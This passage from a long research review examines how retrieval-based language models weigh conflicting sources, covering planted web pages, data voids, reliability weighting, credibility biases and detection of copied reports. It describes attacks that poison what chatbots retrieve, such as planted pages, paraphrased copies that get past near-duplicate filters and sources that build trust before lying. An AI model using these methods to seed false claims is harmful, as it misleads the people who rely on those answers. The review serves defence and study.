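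Ignoring all such reports would be a mistake, though. A systematic review that pools forty clinical trials is also one document that summarizes many sources, and it may well be right when nine older web pages are wrong. Unlike the invented archives, the forty trials can be looked up. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a system require corroboration from several sources before it overturns an established fact. This rule would block the claim based on fifteen invented archives, but it would also delay acceptance of the historian's finding until someone else had visited the real archive.

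### Planted pages on the public web

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist and put Germain first. Schneier (2026) quotes Germain's account of the results in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude "wasn't fooled". The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added the words "this is not satire", they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search, because developers don't retrain their models within a day.

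In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain reported finding companies that used similar methods for medical products and financial advice. Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it.

In an earlier case, scientists invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" as a test. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all presenting it as real in April 2024. Some of these answers went to people who had asked about the condition by name, but others went to people who had asked only about discoloured eyelids.

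### Attack, or a lack of other pages?

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search trend for hot-dog-eating journalists is a flat line. Almost nobody searches for the topic, so one page can easily dominate it. Researchers call this a data void, a topic on which good sources have written little or nothing.

The same explanation is central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. The network has about 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). NewsGuard regarded the republishing as "LLM grooming", a deliberate attempt to fill the web with text that chatbots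 will pick up.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in a Harvard journal, disputes this. Its researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025, repeated them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, all in response to narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

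The low rate is fairly convincing for ordinary questions, although 13 prompts on a single day is a small sample. The argument from clustering is weaker, because an attacker would sensibly choose topics that nobody else has covered, which would produce the same pattern. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this, and a Lawfare article describes how disinformation exploits data voids. According to the audit, people may also create some voids artificially. An attack and a void can easily occur together, and the void would explain why so few pages contradict the planted one. Bixonimania fits the void explanation less well, since honest pages about discoloured eyelids surely exist, but the reports don't show which pages the chatbots had retrieved.

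On either reading, these cases differ from the brewery example. No other page competed with Germain's, so even a perfect rule for combining sources would have had only one source to work with. The closest public example of one page against several came afterwards, when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page claiming a later hot-dog title. The chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain guesses that other pages had by then strengthened the original claim in search results, including the BBC article that repeated it to say it was false.

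## Weighing sources by their reliability

A source's record of accuracy is an obvious reason to believe one page over nine others that disagree. If a system knows how often each source is right, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much weight to give each report. Usually it doesn't know, and the common way to estimate a source's accuracy relies on the same majority that the record was supposed to help check.

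### The weight of a single report

Suppose a source is right with probability p, whichever date is true. If the brewery opened in 1847, the source reports 1847 with probability p. If the brewery opened in 1874, the source reports 1847 only by mistake, with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, a report of 1847 multiplies the odds of 1847 against 1874 by the ratio of these two probabilities:

odds after = odds before × p / (1 − p)

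A second source that errs independently multiplies the odds again, by its own ratio. On the log-odds scale multiplication becomes addition, so each report adds a fixed weight to the side it supports:

w = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, an accuracy of 60% gives a weight of 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60. A source that guesses by tossing a coin has a weight of zero. One that is right only 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, so its report of 1847 is evidence for 1874.

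Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that no rule makes fewer errors than log-odds weighting. The proof assumes that the sources' accuracies are known, that the sources err independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. Berend and Kontorovich consider only independence truly restrictive, because the starting odds are easy to estimate from data. If those odds are unequal, they add one more term to the weighted sum. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) derives the same weights by comparing the probabilities of opposite outcomes. When nine sources oppose one, either the nine are right and the one is wrong, or the reverse, and the best rule picks the more probable of the two.

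A single accuracy figure can mislead if a source favours one kind of answer. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) gave each radiologist two figures, one for recognising cancers and one for recognising healthy tissue. If the advertising agency always gives the older of two dates, it will be right whenever the older date is true, and may build up a decent record. But its report has a weight of zero, because the agency would have given the older date whichever one was true.

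### The Condorcet jury theorem

If all sources are equally accurate, they get equal weight and the best rule is an ordinary majority vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how well such a vote performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for voters who each have the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. As the (odd) number of voters grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches one.

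If nine sources are each 60% accurate, their majority is right about 73% of the time, and with ninety-nine such sources this rises to about 98%. If each source is 40% accurate, adding sources makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

Adding voters can make a majority vote less accurate when the new voters are less reliable. If a historian is right 98% of the time and eight other people are each right 60% of the time, an equal vote among the nine is right only 82% of the time. Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the voter's accuracy prevents this loss, because the historian's vote then has a weight of 3.89 and outweighs the other eight, which total 3.24.

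Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence. If every website relies on one gazetteer, adding websites can't make the majority more accurate than the gazetteer.

### Nine ordinary sources against one good one

Now let nine independent sources of accuracy 0.6 report 1874, and start with even odds. Their weights total 9 × 0.405 = 3.65. Whether 1847 is the better answer depends on the dissenter's accuracy:

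| Accuracy of the dissenter | Weight | Probability that 1847 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.33 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.72 |

A source that is right 98% of the time overall is right only 56% of the time when these nine sources all disagree with it. Their disagreement is evidence that its report may be one of its rare mistakes.

The dissenter's break-even accuracy is about 97.5%, but this depends heavily on how accurate the majority is. If the nine sources in the majority were each 55% accurate, the dissenter would need only 86%. If they were each 70% accurate, the dissenter would need 99.95%, which hardly any source could reach and nobody could verify. The starting odds also matter. If 1874 was twice as likely as 1847 before anyone read the pages, the chance that a 98% accurate dissenter is right drops from 56% to 39%.

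Weighting sources by reliability can let a lone source override a consensus, but only if that source is excellent and the others are mediocre. The system also needs quite precise estimates of each source's accuracy, since the difference between 95% and 98% changes the answer.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where observers may record different answers and the true one may never become available. Raykar and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg problem, because we need the true answers to find out which observers are accurate, and vice versa.

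Dawid and Skene's solution is to estimate both in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to combine people's labels of video clips, sets it out in four steps:

1. Estimate the most likely answer to each question from the reports. Raykar and colleagues use the share of votes for each answer as the starting estimate.
2. Treat these estimates as true and compute how often each source was wrong.
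3. Estimate the answers again, now taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of rounds.

The full method works with probabilities rather than firm answers. If an answer has a probability of 80%, a source that gave it gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer. No round makes the observed reports less probable under the model, which is why Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure". However, it is only sure to reach a local maximum, a solution that small changes can't improve. Raykar and colleagues suggest restarting from different estimates to reduce the risk of missing a better solution.

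*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that, when the method's assumptions hold, its error rate is exponentially small and it estimates each worker's ability accurately.

Results on real data are less reassuring. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2026) compared several methods on six sets of labels from human workers. Dawid and Skene's method beat majority voting on one set, by 94.0% to 90.5%, and lost on the other five. On one of those five, which had two evenly balanced answers, it scored 50.2% against 88.7% for majority voting. A score that close to guessing suggests that the run failed or had a bad starting point, so it may not be a fair measure of the method. A simpler method, iterative weighted majority voting, matched or beat majority voting on all six sets, with gains of up to nine percentage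 points.

Purificato and colleagues also show that weighting does not help when all workers share one error rate and that rate is lower than the prior probability of either answer, because the majority already gives the best possible answer to every question. Their analysis excludes workers who deliberately mislead.

### Cross-checking websites

Database researchers call the same kind of loop "truth discovery" when the sources are websites or databases. These sources cover only some of the questions, and their answers aren't limited to a short list. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts the loop to language models in a method called Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG).

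RA-RAG keeps each source's documents apart. For every test question, the model answers from one source at a time, or replies "I don't know" if that source has nothing relevant. Software then groups answers that mean the same thing. All sources start with equal weight, and the weighted majority supplies a provisional answer to each question. A source's reliability, ŵ, is the share of its answers that match the provisional ones, leaving out its "I don't know" replies. The system converts this into a weight,

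v = N · ŵ − 1

where N is the number of sources, and repeats the process. When a user later asks a question, the system consults sources in order of reliability until four have given an answer, and takes a weighted vote among those four.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated sources, using 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 others to measure accuracy. In the harshest test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B:

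| Mostly false sources, out of nine | Ordinary RAG | Plain majority | RA-RAG | Weights from true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

When seven of nine sources are mostly false, RA-RAG does as well as a system that knows the true reliabilities. The test's design explains why cross-checking still works. The researchers wrote nine wrong answers for every question, and each false source picked one at random. Sources had relevant documents for 60% of questions, so on average about 1.5 sources gave the right answer, while about 0.4 gave any particular wrong one. The right answer was usually still the most popular. If the false sources had all given the same wrong answer, an average of 3.9 sources would have supported it, and the loop would have begun by treating the unreliable sources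 as reliable.

RA-RAG can choose a lone source's answer over the majority's. For one question about when a television series would return, two sources gave November 2018 and a third gave November 2017. The system had estimated the reliability of the first two at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89, and it correctly chose 2017.

This weighting would give the historian less of an advantage. With ten sources (N = 10), a reliability of 0.98 gives a weight of 8.8 and one of 0.6 gives a weight of 5, so two ordinary sources would outvote an almost perfect one. This is because the weight rises linearly with reliability, while log-odds weights rise steeply near 100%. Hwang and colleagues do allow a smaller N. If N were 2, the number of dates in dispute, the historian would beat three ordinary sources (0.96 against 0.60) but still lose to nine (1.80).

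The language model can also distort the estimates. When a source had no relevant documents, Llama-3-8B often answered from memory and got 26% of trivia questions right, which would have made the source seem more reliable than it was. Hwang and colleagues therefore added a filter that replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the retrieved documents don't support it. In a test where the false sources had few relevant documents, the filter raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%.

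They also rated three real sources: two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The system turned each of their claims into a yes-or-no question and checked it against the top 20 Google News results. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, while fact-checkers found 16.5%. It estimated 53.9% for the other politician and 66.0% for the X account, compared with the fact-checkers' 60.6% and 73.8%. These estimates are good, but journalists had already written extensively about many of the claims. The researchers expect the method to struggle on specialised topics with few other references, which probably include the founding date of a brewery.

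### How a mistaken majority confirms itself

Suppose ten local-history websites answer the same 100 questions, each of which has two possible answers. One site, run by a historian, gets them all right. The other nine copy a gazetteer that is right on 60.

The estimation loop starts with the majority answer, which is always the gazetteer's. The nine sites match it on all 100 questions and the historian matches it on 60, so the loop rates the sites at 100% and the historian at 60%, the reverse of the truth. In the next round the sites have even more weight, so the answers stay the same.

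Every correction the historian publishes makes this worse, because a source that often corrects the others is often alone, and its estimated reliability falls each time. The loop then rejects valid corrections with more confidence than a plain vote would.

The outcome is different if the nine sites are each right 60% of the time but make independent mistakes. The majority is then right on about 73 questions. The historian agrees with it on about the same number, while each site agrees with it on only about 66. The historian therefore has the highest rating after one round, and later rounds widen the gap.

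Cross-checking can therefore find a good source among poor ones, but it can't correct an error that most sources share. Asking more questions won't help, because the same 40 disagreements would appear if the historian were perfect and the gazetteer bad, or the reverse. Li and colleagues found wrong majorities in real stock and flight data.

### Questions with known answers

A system can break the circle by testing sources on questions whose answers have been established independently. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines this with Dawid and Skene's method. Two language models sorted developers' code comments into categories, and 400 human labels supplied the starting estimates of each model's error rates. The method then iterated over the rest of the data. These estimates are a better starting point than a majority vote,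 particularly with only two annotators, but later rounds can drift away from them.

Raykar and colleagues also suggest giving an expert a favourable prior when there is reason to trust that expert. This has the same effect as crediting the expert with imaginary past successes. A county archive could receive such a prior before the system has checked any of its pages. Whoever sets the prior decides which sources the system weights more heavily, so a bad choice could entrench an error just as a bad majority can.

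A short record makes it hard to tell whether a lone dissenter is accurate enough to outweigh a consensus. Suppose a check of forty of the historian's pages finds no mistakes. The raw accuracy estimate is 40/40, which gives the historian infinite weight. A standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, for an estimate of 41/42, or 97.6%. Against the nine ordinary sources, 1847 then has a probability of 52%. If the check had found one mistake, the estimate would be 40/42 and the probability 34%, so one mistake on an unrelated page would reverse the conclusion about the brewery. Showing with 95% confidence that the historian is above the break-even accuracy would take nearly 120 checked pages without a mistake.

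Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for sources whose accuracy is poorly known, the estimated accuracy minus one half. It never becomes infinite, but they note that it can't make use of a single highly competent expert. In the brewery example, even a dissenter with a perfect record would have a weight of 0.5, while the nine would total 0.9. This rule helps prevent a source with a short lucky streak from overriding the others, but a lone dissenter could never outweigh those nine, even when correct.

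The questions used to test a source's reliability have to resemble the disputed one. A website can answer a thousand easy questions correctly by copying an encyclopedia, but that is little evidence of its accuracy when it contradicts every other source.

The hardest case for reliability weighting is a source that earns trust and then lies. The advertising agency could publish forty accurate pages on local history and put its false date on the forty-first. At that point its record is identical to the historian's, so any rule based on past accuracy must give both the same weight. Hwang and colleagues raise the related case of hackers taking over a reliable account, and propose updating reliability estimates continuously. This would reduce the damage on later questions, but it would come too late for the brewery's date, the only one the agency wanted to change.

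### Whether language models weigh credibility themselves

Most RAG systems have no separate reliability weights, so any weighing happens inside the model. The text may name a newspaper or a government agency, and the model has learned something about which of them people trust.

Schuster and colleagues measured this preference in the same study that tested repetition, published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They attributed 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables to invented governments, newspapers, private individuals or social media users. They compared the probability the model gave an answer with and without the attribution, to control for any preference for the answer itself.

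All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual, and governments ranked first overall, with newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had weak effects.

These preferences resemble reliability weights, but they depend on the type of source, not on its record. They would count against the historian, a private individual, even after forty accurate pages. They might also help the agency if it named its website after an archive, because the model is given only the label.

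Repeating a less credible source's table can reverse these preferences, partly because repetition can have a larger effect than the type of source. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, favoured government sources over social media by only 3.4 percentage points, but repetition shifted its preference by 33.2 points.

Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by training a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt to consider the sources, this training cut the effect from 33.2 to 7.2 points in the government and social media comparison, and the model's preference for government rose to 9.1 points. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to new kinds of source. However, the repeated tables were exact copies, and the researchers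 don't know whether the method generalises to more realistic settings.

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CONFACT, a dataset that tests credibility on real web pages. The researchers started with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed a conflict for 287 of those. The correct answer was "no" for 486 of the 611.

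That imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure. With Llama-3.1, a majority vote among passages was 79.9% accurate, but always answering "no" would have scored 79.5%. The researchers therefore also report macro-F1, which averages performance on the true and the false claims. Majority voting scored 46.0 on this measure, compared with 66.1 when the model read the passages together and answered.

The researchers then gave the models descriptions of each outlet's reliability from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. In one variant, a language model used search results to write descriptions of unrated outlets. The researchers tried 14 ways of using this information and compared them with four methods that ignored it. With it, the best macro-F1 score on the 611 claims rose from 68.5 to 69.3 for Llama-3.1, from 69.5 to 70.5 for Qwen-2 and from 71.5 to 73.9 for Mistral. These gains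 are small, and may come partly from picking the best of 14 results. The paper's text reports a 10-point improvement for Llama-3.1, but its results show 3.2 points over direct answering.

Descriptions placed next to the passages generally helped when the model answered directly, but using credibility scores to choose which passages it read often hurt performance. Mistral's macro-F1, for example, fell from 70.8 to at most 70.0. Ge and colleagues suggest that a credible outlet may not have the most relevant passage, and that strict filtering can remove evidence the model needs to recognise a false claim.

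The ratings were another weakness. Media Bias/Fact Check flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, and the human annotators had judged 69.8% of those flagged sources trustworthy. The descriptions written by a language model also covered unrated outlets, which would include most local historians, but using them did not clearly improve on using the published ratings alone.

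## Counting independent sources when documents copy one another

Nine pages that are each right 60% of the time have a combined log-odds weight of 3.65, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose three of the brewery websites copied 1874 from a gazetteer, three from an anniversary supplement in the local newspaper and three from an old tourist leaflet, and none of the nine checked the date. Those three documents are the evidence roots, the original records from which the pages derive. If each root is right 60% of the time and the three err independently, the combined weight for 1874 is only 3 × 0.405 = 1.22.

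If the dissenter is right 95% of the time, the probability that 1847 is correct rises from 0.33 with nine independent pages to 0.85 with three roots. The accuracy at which the dissenter is as likely to be right as the consensus falls from about 97.5% to 77%, a much more realistic standard for a local historian. If all nine pages derive from the gazetteer alone, the probability rises to 0.93, and any dissenter more accurate than the gazetteer should be preferred.

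Counting roots can reduce both kinds of error, which a fixed preference for or against the majority can't do. It gives less weight to nine honest websites that repeat a misprint, and it would do the same to nine pages that the advertising agency wrote. But it is difficult to find out which pages share a root.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and have independent evidence for another. For example, two of the brewery websites might both take the founding date from the gazetteer but rely on interviews with different former brewers for the closure. A system therefore has to check whether two websites are independent on each claim, rather than once for everything they publish.

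### Identical reports, different evidence

Can a system work out the roots by reading the pages carefully? Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no method can always do so. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant poses as many. Bara extends the idea to evidence. If Θ is the truth, R the reports a system already has and Z a further report, then Z is an "epistemic Sybil" when

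I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition means that anyone who already has R learns nothing more about the truth from Z. It does not depend on wording, authorship or motive, so an honest translation of an earlier article can meet it as easily as a planted copy can.

The proof needs only two reports. Each is right with probability 0.7, both say "yes", and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is 0.70. If the second author investigated separately, it is

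0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

As with the two versions of the brewery story, a rule that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases. Even the best compromise, about 0.772, is off by 0.072 in each case. The rule fails even though Bara gives it the accuracy of the reports.

The theorem rules out a method that is always right, but methods that are usually right remain possible. For example, two pages that share six consecutive sentences probably share an author or a source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* states that text alone determines the grouping exactly when all situations with the same visible text have the same grouping. The brewery pages don't meet this condition because nine short pages giving 1874 could come from one gazetteer or from nine visits to the archive.

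### The effective number of sources

When several reports share a source, those after the first can still add information. Suppose several people read the same smudged ledger. Each may misread it in a different way, so a second reading helps, but no number of readings can correct a mistake the clerk made when writing it. Bara derives how much the extra readings add when the reports are numbers.

The root E differs from the truth Θ by an error ε with variance σ². Each report Rᵢ differs from the root by its own reading error ηᵢ, with variance ν²:

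E = Θ + ε

Rᵢ = E + ηᵢ

Averaging m reports shrinks the reading errors but leaves the root's error as it was. The variance of the average is therefore

σ² + ν²/m

Now let v = σ² + ν² be the variance of a single report, and let ρ = σ²/v be the share of it that comes from the root. This ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Substituting σ² = ρv and ν² = (1 − ρ)v gives

σ² + ν²/m = v · [1 + ρ(m − 1)] / m

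The average of n fully independent reports would have variance v/n. The m related reports are thus worth as much as this number of independent ones:

m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Nine reports count as nine if ρ is 0, as 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and as one if ρ is 1. Even a million reports would count as no more than 2 if ρ is 0.5, because m_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people sampled from the same household or village. It is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution, all reports have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. A choice between two dates doesn't meet these conditions. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* gives exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports when the correlation is 0.3 and 1.27 when it is 0.6,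 while the formula gives 1.88 and 1.36. The formula is a fair approximation here, but it slightly overstates how many independent reports the three are worth.

The same method applies to the brewery. If the three websites in each group made some errors of their own, so that the correlation within a group was 0.3, the nine pages would have a total weight of about 2.10. The 95% accurate dissenter would then be right with probability 0.70, compared with 0.85 if the pages in each group were pure copies and 0.33 if all nine were independent. The dissenter's probability of being right therefore depends heavily on the correlation among the web pages, which nobody knows in practice.

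### Many reports from one memo

Bara tested the consequences with a small language model that read short memos about invented companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one division directly and described two others by percentages, so the model had to do arithmetic to estimate the total. The memo's total also differed slightly from the company's true revenue. One method combined the model's estimates as if they were all independent, while another accounted for which estimates came from the same memo. Each method produced an interval meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

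Intervals calculated as if the reports were independent contained the true value in 94.0% of 300 cases when there was one report from one memo, but in only 26.3% when there were 32 reports from the same memo. The extra reports made the interval much narrower without making the estimate much more accurate. With a method that accounted for the shared memo, the rate stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%.

A second test kept the number of reports at 16 and changed the number of memos. When all 16 came from one memo, the intervals that assumed independence were right 40.0% of the time. When each report had its own memo, both methods were right 92.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the shared memo caused the overconfidence.

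The root-aware method still fell short of 95% because the model tended to repeat arithmetic mistakes when it reread a memo. Bara's estimates imply that 32 readings gave only about as much information as 1.2 independent reports. Allowing for these repeated mistakes brought the intervals' coverage back to between 94.0% and 95.3%, though Bara added this correction after the simpler method had fallen short. The experiment used one small model and one kind of document, so the exact figures won't carry over to web search.

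Asking another model to review the combined evidence may not help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drawing on one shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports.

### How copies spread and how models respond

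News outlets routinely copy one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for nearly identical text in different outlets, and linked 18.9% of them to at least one near-copy. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was only about 28% of a larger collection and would have missed many matching articles. Of the 150 linked pairs the researchers labelled, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by text such as login notices, but removing that text hardly changed the share.

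Language models can also produce more copies of an account. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write articles from a mixture of true and false reports over five rounds. In one condition, articles from earlier rounds became source material for later ones. By the last round, complete false claims appeared 7.29 percentage points more often in that condition than when outside material filled the same slots, although explicit endorsement of them was 8.33 points lower. A writer can repeat a date from an article that says only "some accounts give 1874", even though the article doesn't endorse it. The size of the effect varied between facts and models, and most of the outside reports were already false.

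*Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested how four models treat copies by showing them 80 false claims about invented people and asking whether each was true. The models received one report, three identical reports from different invented outlets, or three reports in different words. In a further condition, the identical reports came with a note that they were reprints of a single wire story and counted as one source.

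| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models treated reprints as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Outlet names also affected their answers. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, a second account added little to the effect of a second copy.

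Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but accepted none of the claims, whereas it accepted about 64% with a single report, so it did not simply count the three reprints as one source. It also rejected every true claim about invented people. When it was given the note and could answer "unsure", it did so for every claim. A table listing the original source of each report had nearly the same effect. These models are no longer current, and a newer one might draw a more sensible conclusion from the same information.

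Adding copies did not always make models accept more lies. With ten identical reports, phi4 accepted 50% of the lies and Llama 3.2 accepted 44%, both lower than with three reports. Kawada and Kellis also found that most models discount exact repetition more heavily than their formula for single messages predicts. Models therefore seem somewhat sensitive to literal copying, but rewording can get around this, as the paraphrases in Naphade's GroupQA tests suggested.

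### Finding copies in the text

If a note in the prompt is unreliable, a system can remove copies before the model reads anything. The simplest filters detect similar text. *VERIRAG* (2025), a method for checking scientific claims, scores each passage by its highest similarity to any earlier passage and gives redundant passages less weight. Such filters can miss reworded copies and wrongly treat independent findings as copies when their wording is similar.

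A text-similarity detector can miss copies that have been reworded. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the detector caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, by dropping the credit and cutting the end. It caught none of the 600 rewrites by three language models, which had been told to keep every fact, name and number. Bara also cites a benchmark by Lee and Kim in which differently worded passages create false corroboration in a RAG system and get past near-duplicate filters.

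Bara's own test varied wording and ancestry separately. Four reports came either from one memo or from four, and software replaced the explanations in the reports with text in a similar or a different style. A program then grouped the reports by the similarity of these explanations. Changing the style altered the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four altered it by 0.040, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test was deliberately harsh, because the software wrote the new explanations without looking at the evidence, so they could hardly have revealed where that evidence came from. It shows that similarity can mislead completely, but gives little indication of how often it does so on real pages.

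A better clue is whether a report contains anything new. When two journalists cover the same event separately, each usually finds a name, figure or quotation that the other lacks. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* therefore measured the share of named people, places, dates, numbers and quotations in a later report that were missing from an earlier one. It flagged the later report as a copy if that share was below 40%. The test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 added invented details to its rewrites, the share caught fell from 91% to 74%.

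The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. It detected only 17% of 63 pairs in which reporters had worked from the same source, because a reporter who rewrites a press release usually adds a few details. It would probably do no better on the brewery websites. Each might have its own photographs, anecdotes and names, and have taken only a date from the gazetteer.

Even imperfect filtering of copies can make a model accept far fewer lies. In the study's most realistic test, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model one report from each group of detected copies. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 67% to 14% when the attacker used plain rewrites, and from 67% to 34% when the rewrites included invented details. With real reprints it fell from 57% to 9%, but that figure overstates the benefit because the same detector had originally found those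 reprints. Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2, which had relied more on repetition, accepted about 10 points fewer.

Filtering worked better than a rule that accepted any claim with two apparently separate groups behind it. If a detector catches each copy 92% of the time and misses at random, the chance that at least one of ten copies slips through is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. One missed copy looks like the required second source, so sending more copies helps an attacker. The researchers found that misses cluster in certain articles, which makes it less likely in practice that a copy will slip through. The rule also rejects every true claim that only one source has reported, which is a worse fault for the historian. Half of the true claims in the test were of that kind.

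### The cost of discounting too much

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes two opposite mistakes about the origin of a report. Treating a copy as a new observation counts the evidence twice, while treating a new observation as a copy discards evidence. The second mistake makes a system less confident in a consensus, which may seem safer but leaves the system easier to mislead with a planted page that contradicts the consensus.

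Suppose the nine brewery websites each checked the date separately, and the tenth page is the agency's. If the agency's page seems as reliable as each of the others, the probability of 1847 is about 4%. A system that wrongly treats the nine as copies of a single record would raise that probability to 50%. Undercounting the majority in this way makes a hijack more likely, while the opposite error makes the system more likely to miss a correction.

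*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* measured both mistakes on the same problems. Each problem had a hidden answer of either 0 or 1, and two sources each supplied three reports that were individually right 65% of the time. The researchers set the correlation between reports from the same source at four levels. At zero, reports with the same source label erred independently, like three reporters from one newspaper who each went to the archive, and at one, they always agreed. Because the researchers designed the process, they could calculate the correct probability for every set of reports and compare each rule with it. The table gives the average squared distance from the correct probability, so lower is better.

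| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Use only each source's earliest report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Take one majority vote per source | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

Using only each source's earliest report does more harm when the reports are uncorrelated than counting every report does when they are fully correlated. Taking a majority vote within each source does much less harm. It also gives each source a single vote, but uses all three reports to decide that vote.

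The researchers then gave the problems to language models, with and without an instruction to count each source's earliest report once. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right. At zero correlation, they followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. That increase is about a third of the error that even a perfect reasoner would make in predicting the answer. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction made its answers worse by 0.030 at zero correlation and better by 0.030 at full correlation.

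A milder note, which said that copies add nothing and warned against both overcounting and undercounting, barely harmed any of these models. But it also helped Haiku much less at full correlation, by only 0.003. An operator therefore needs to know something about both the model and the documents before choosing an instruction.

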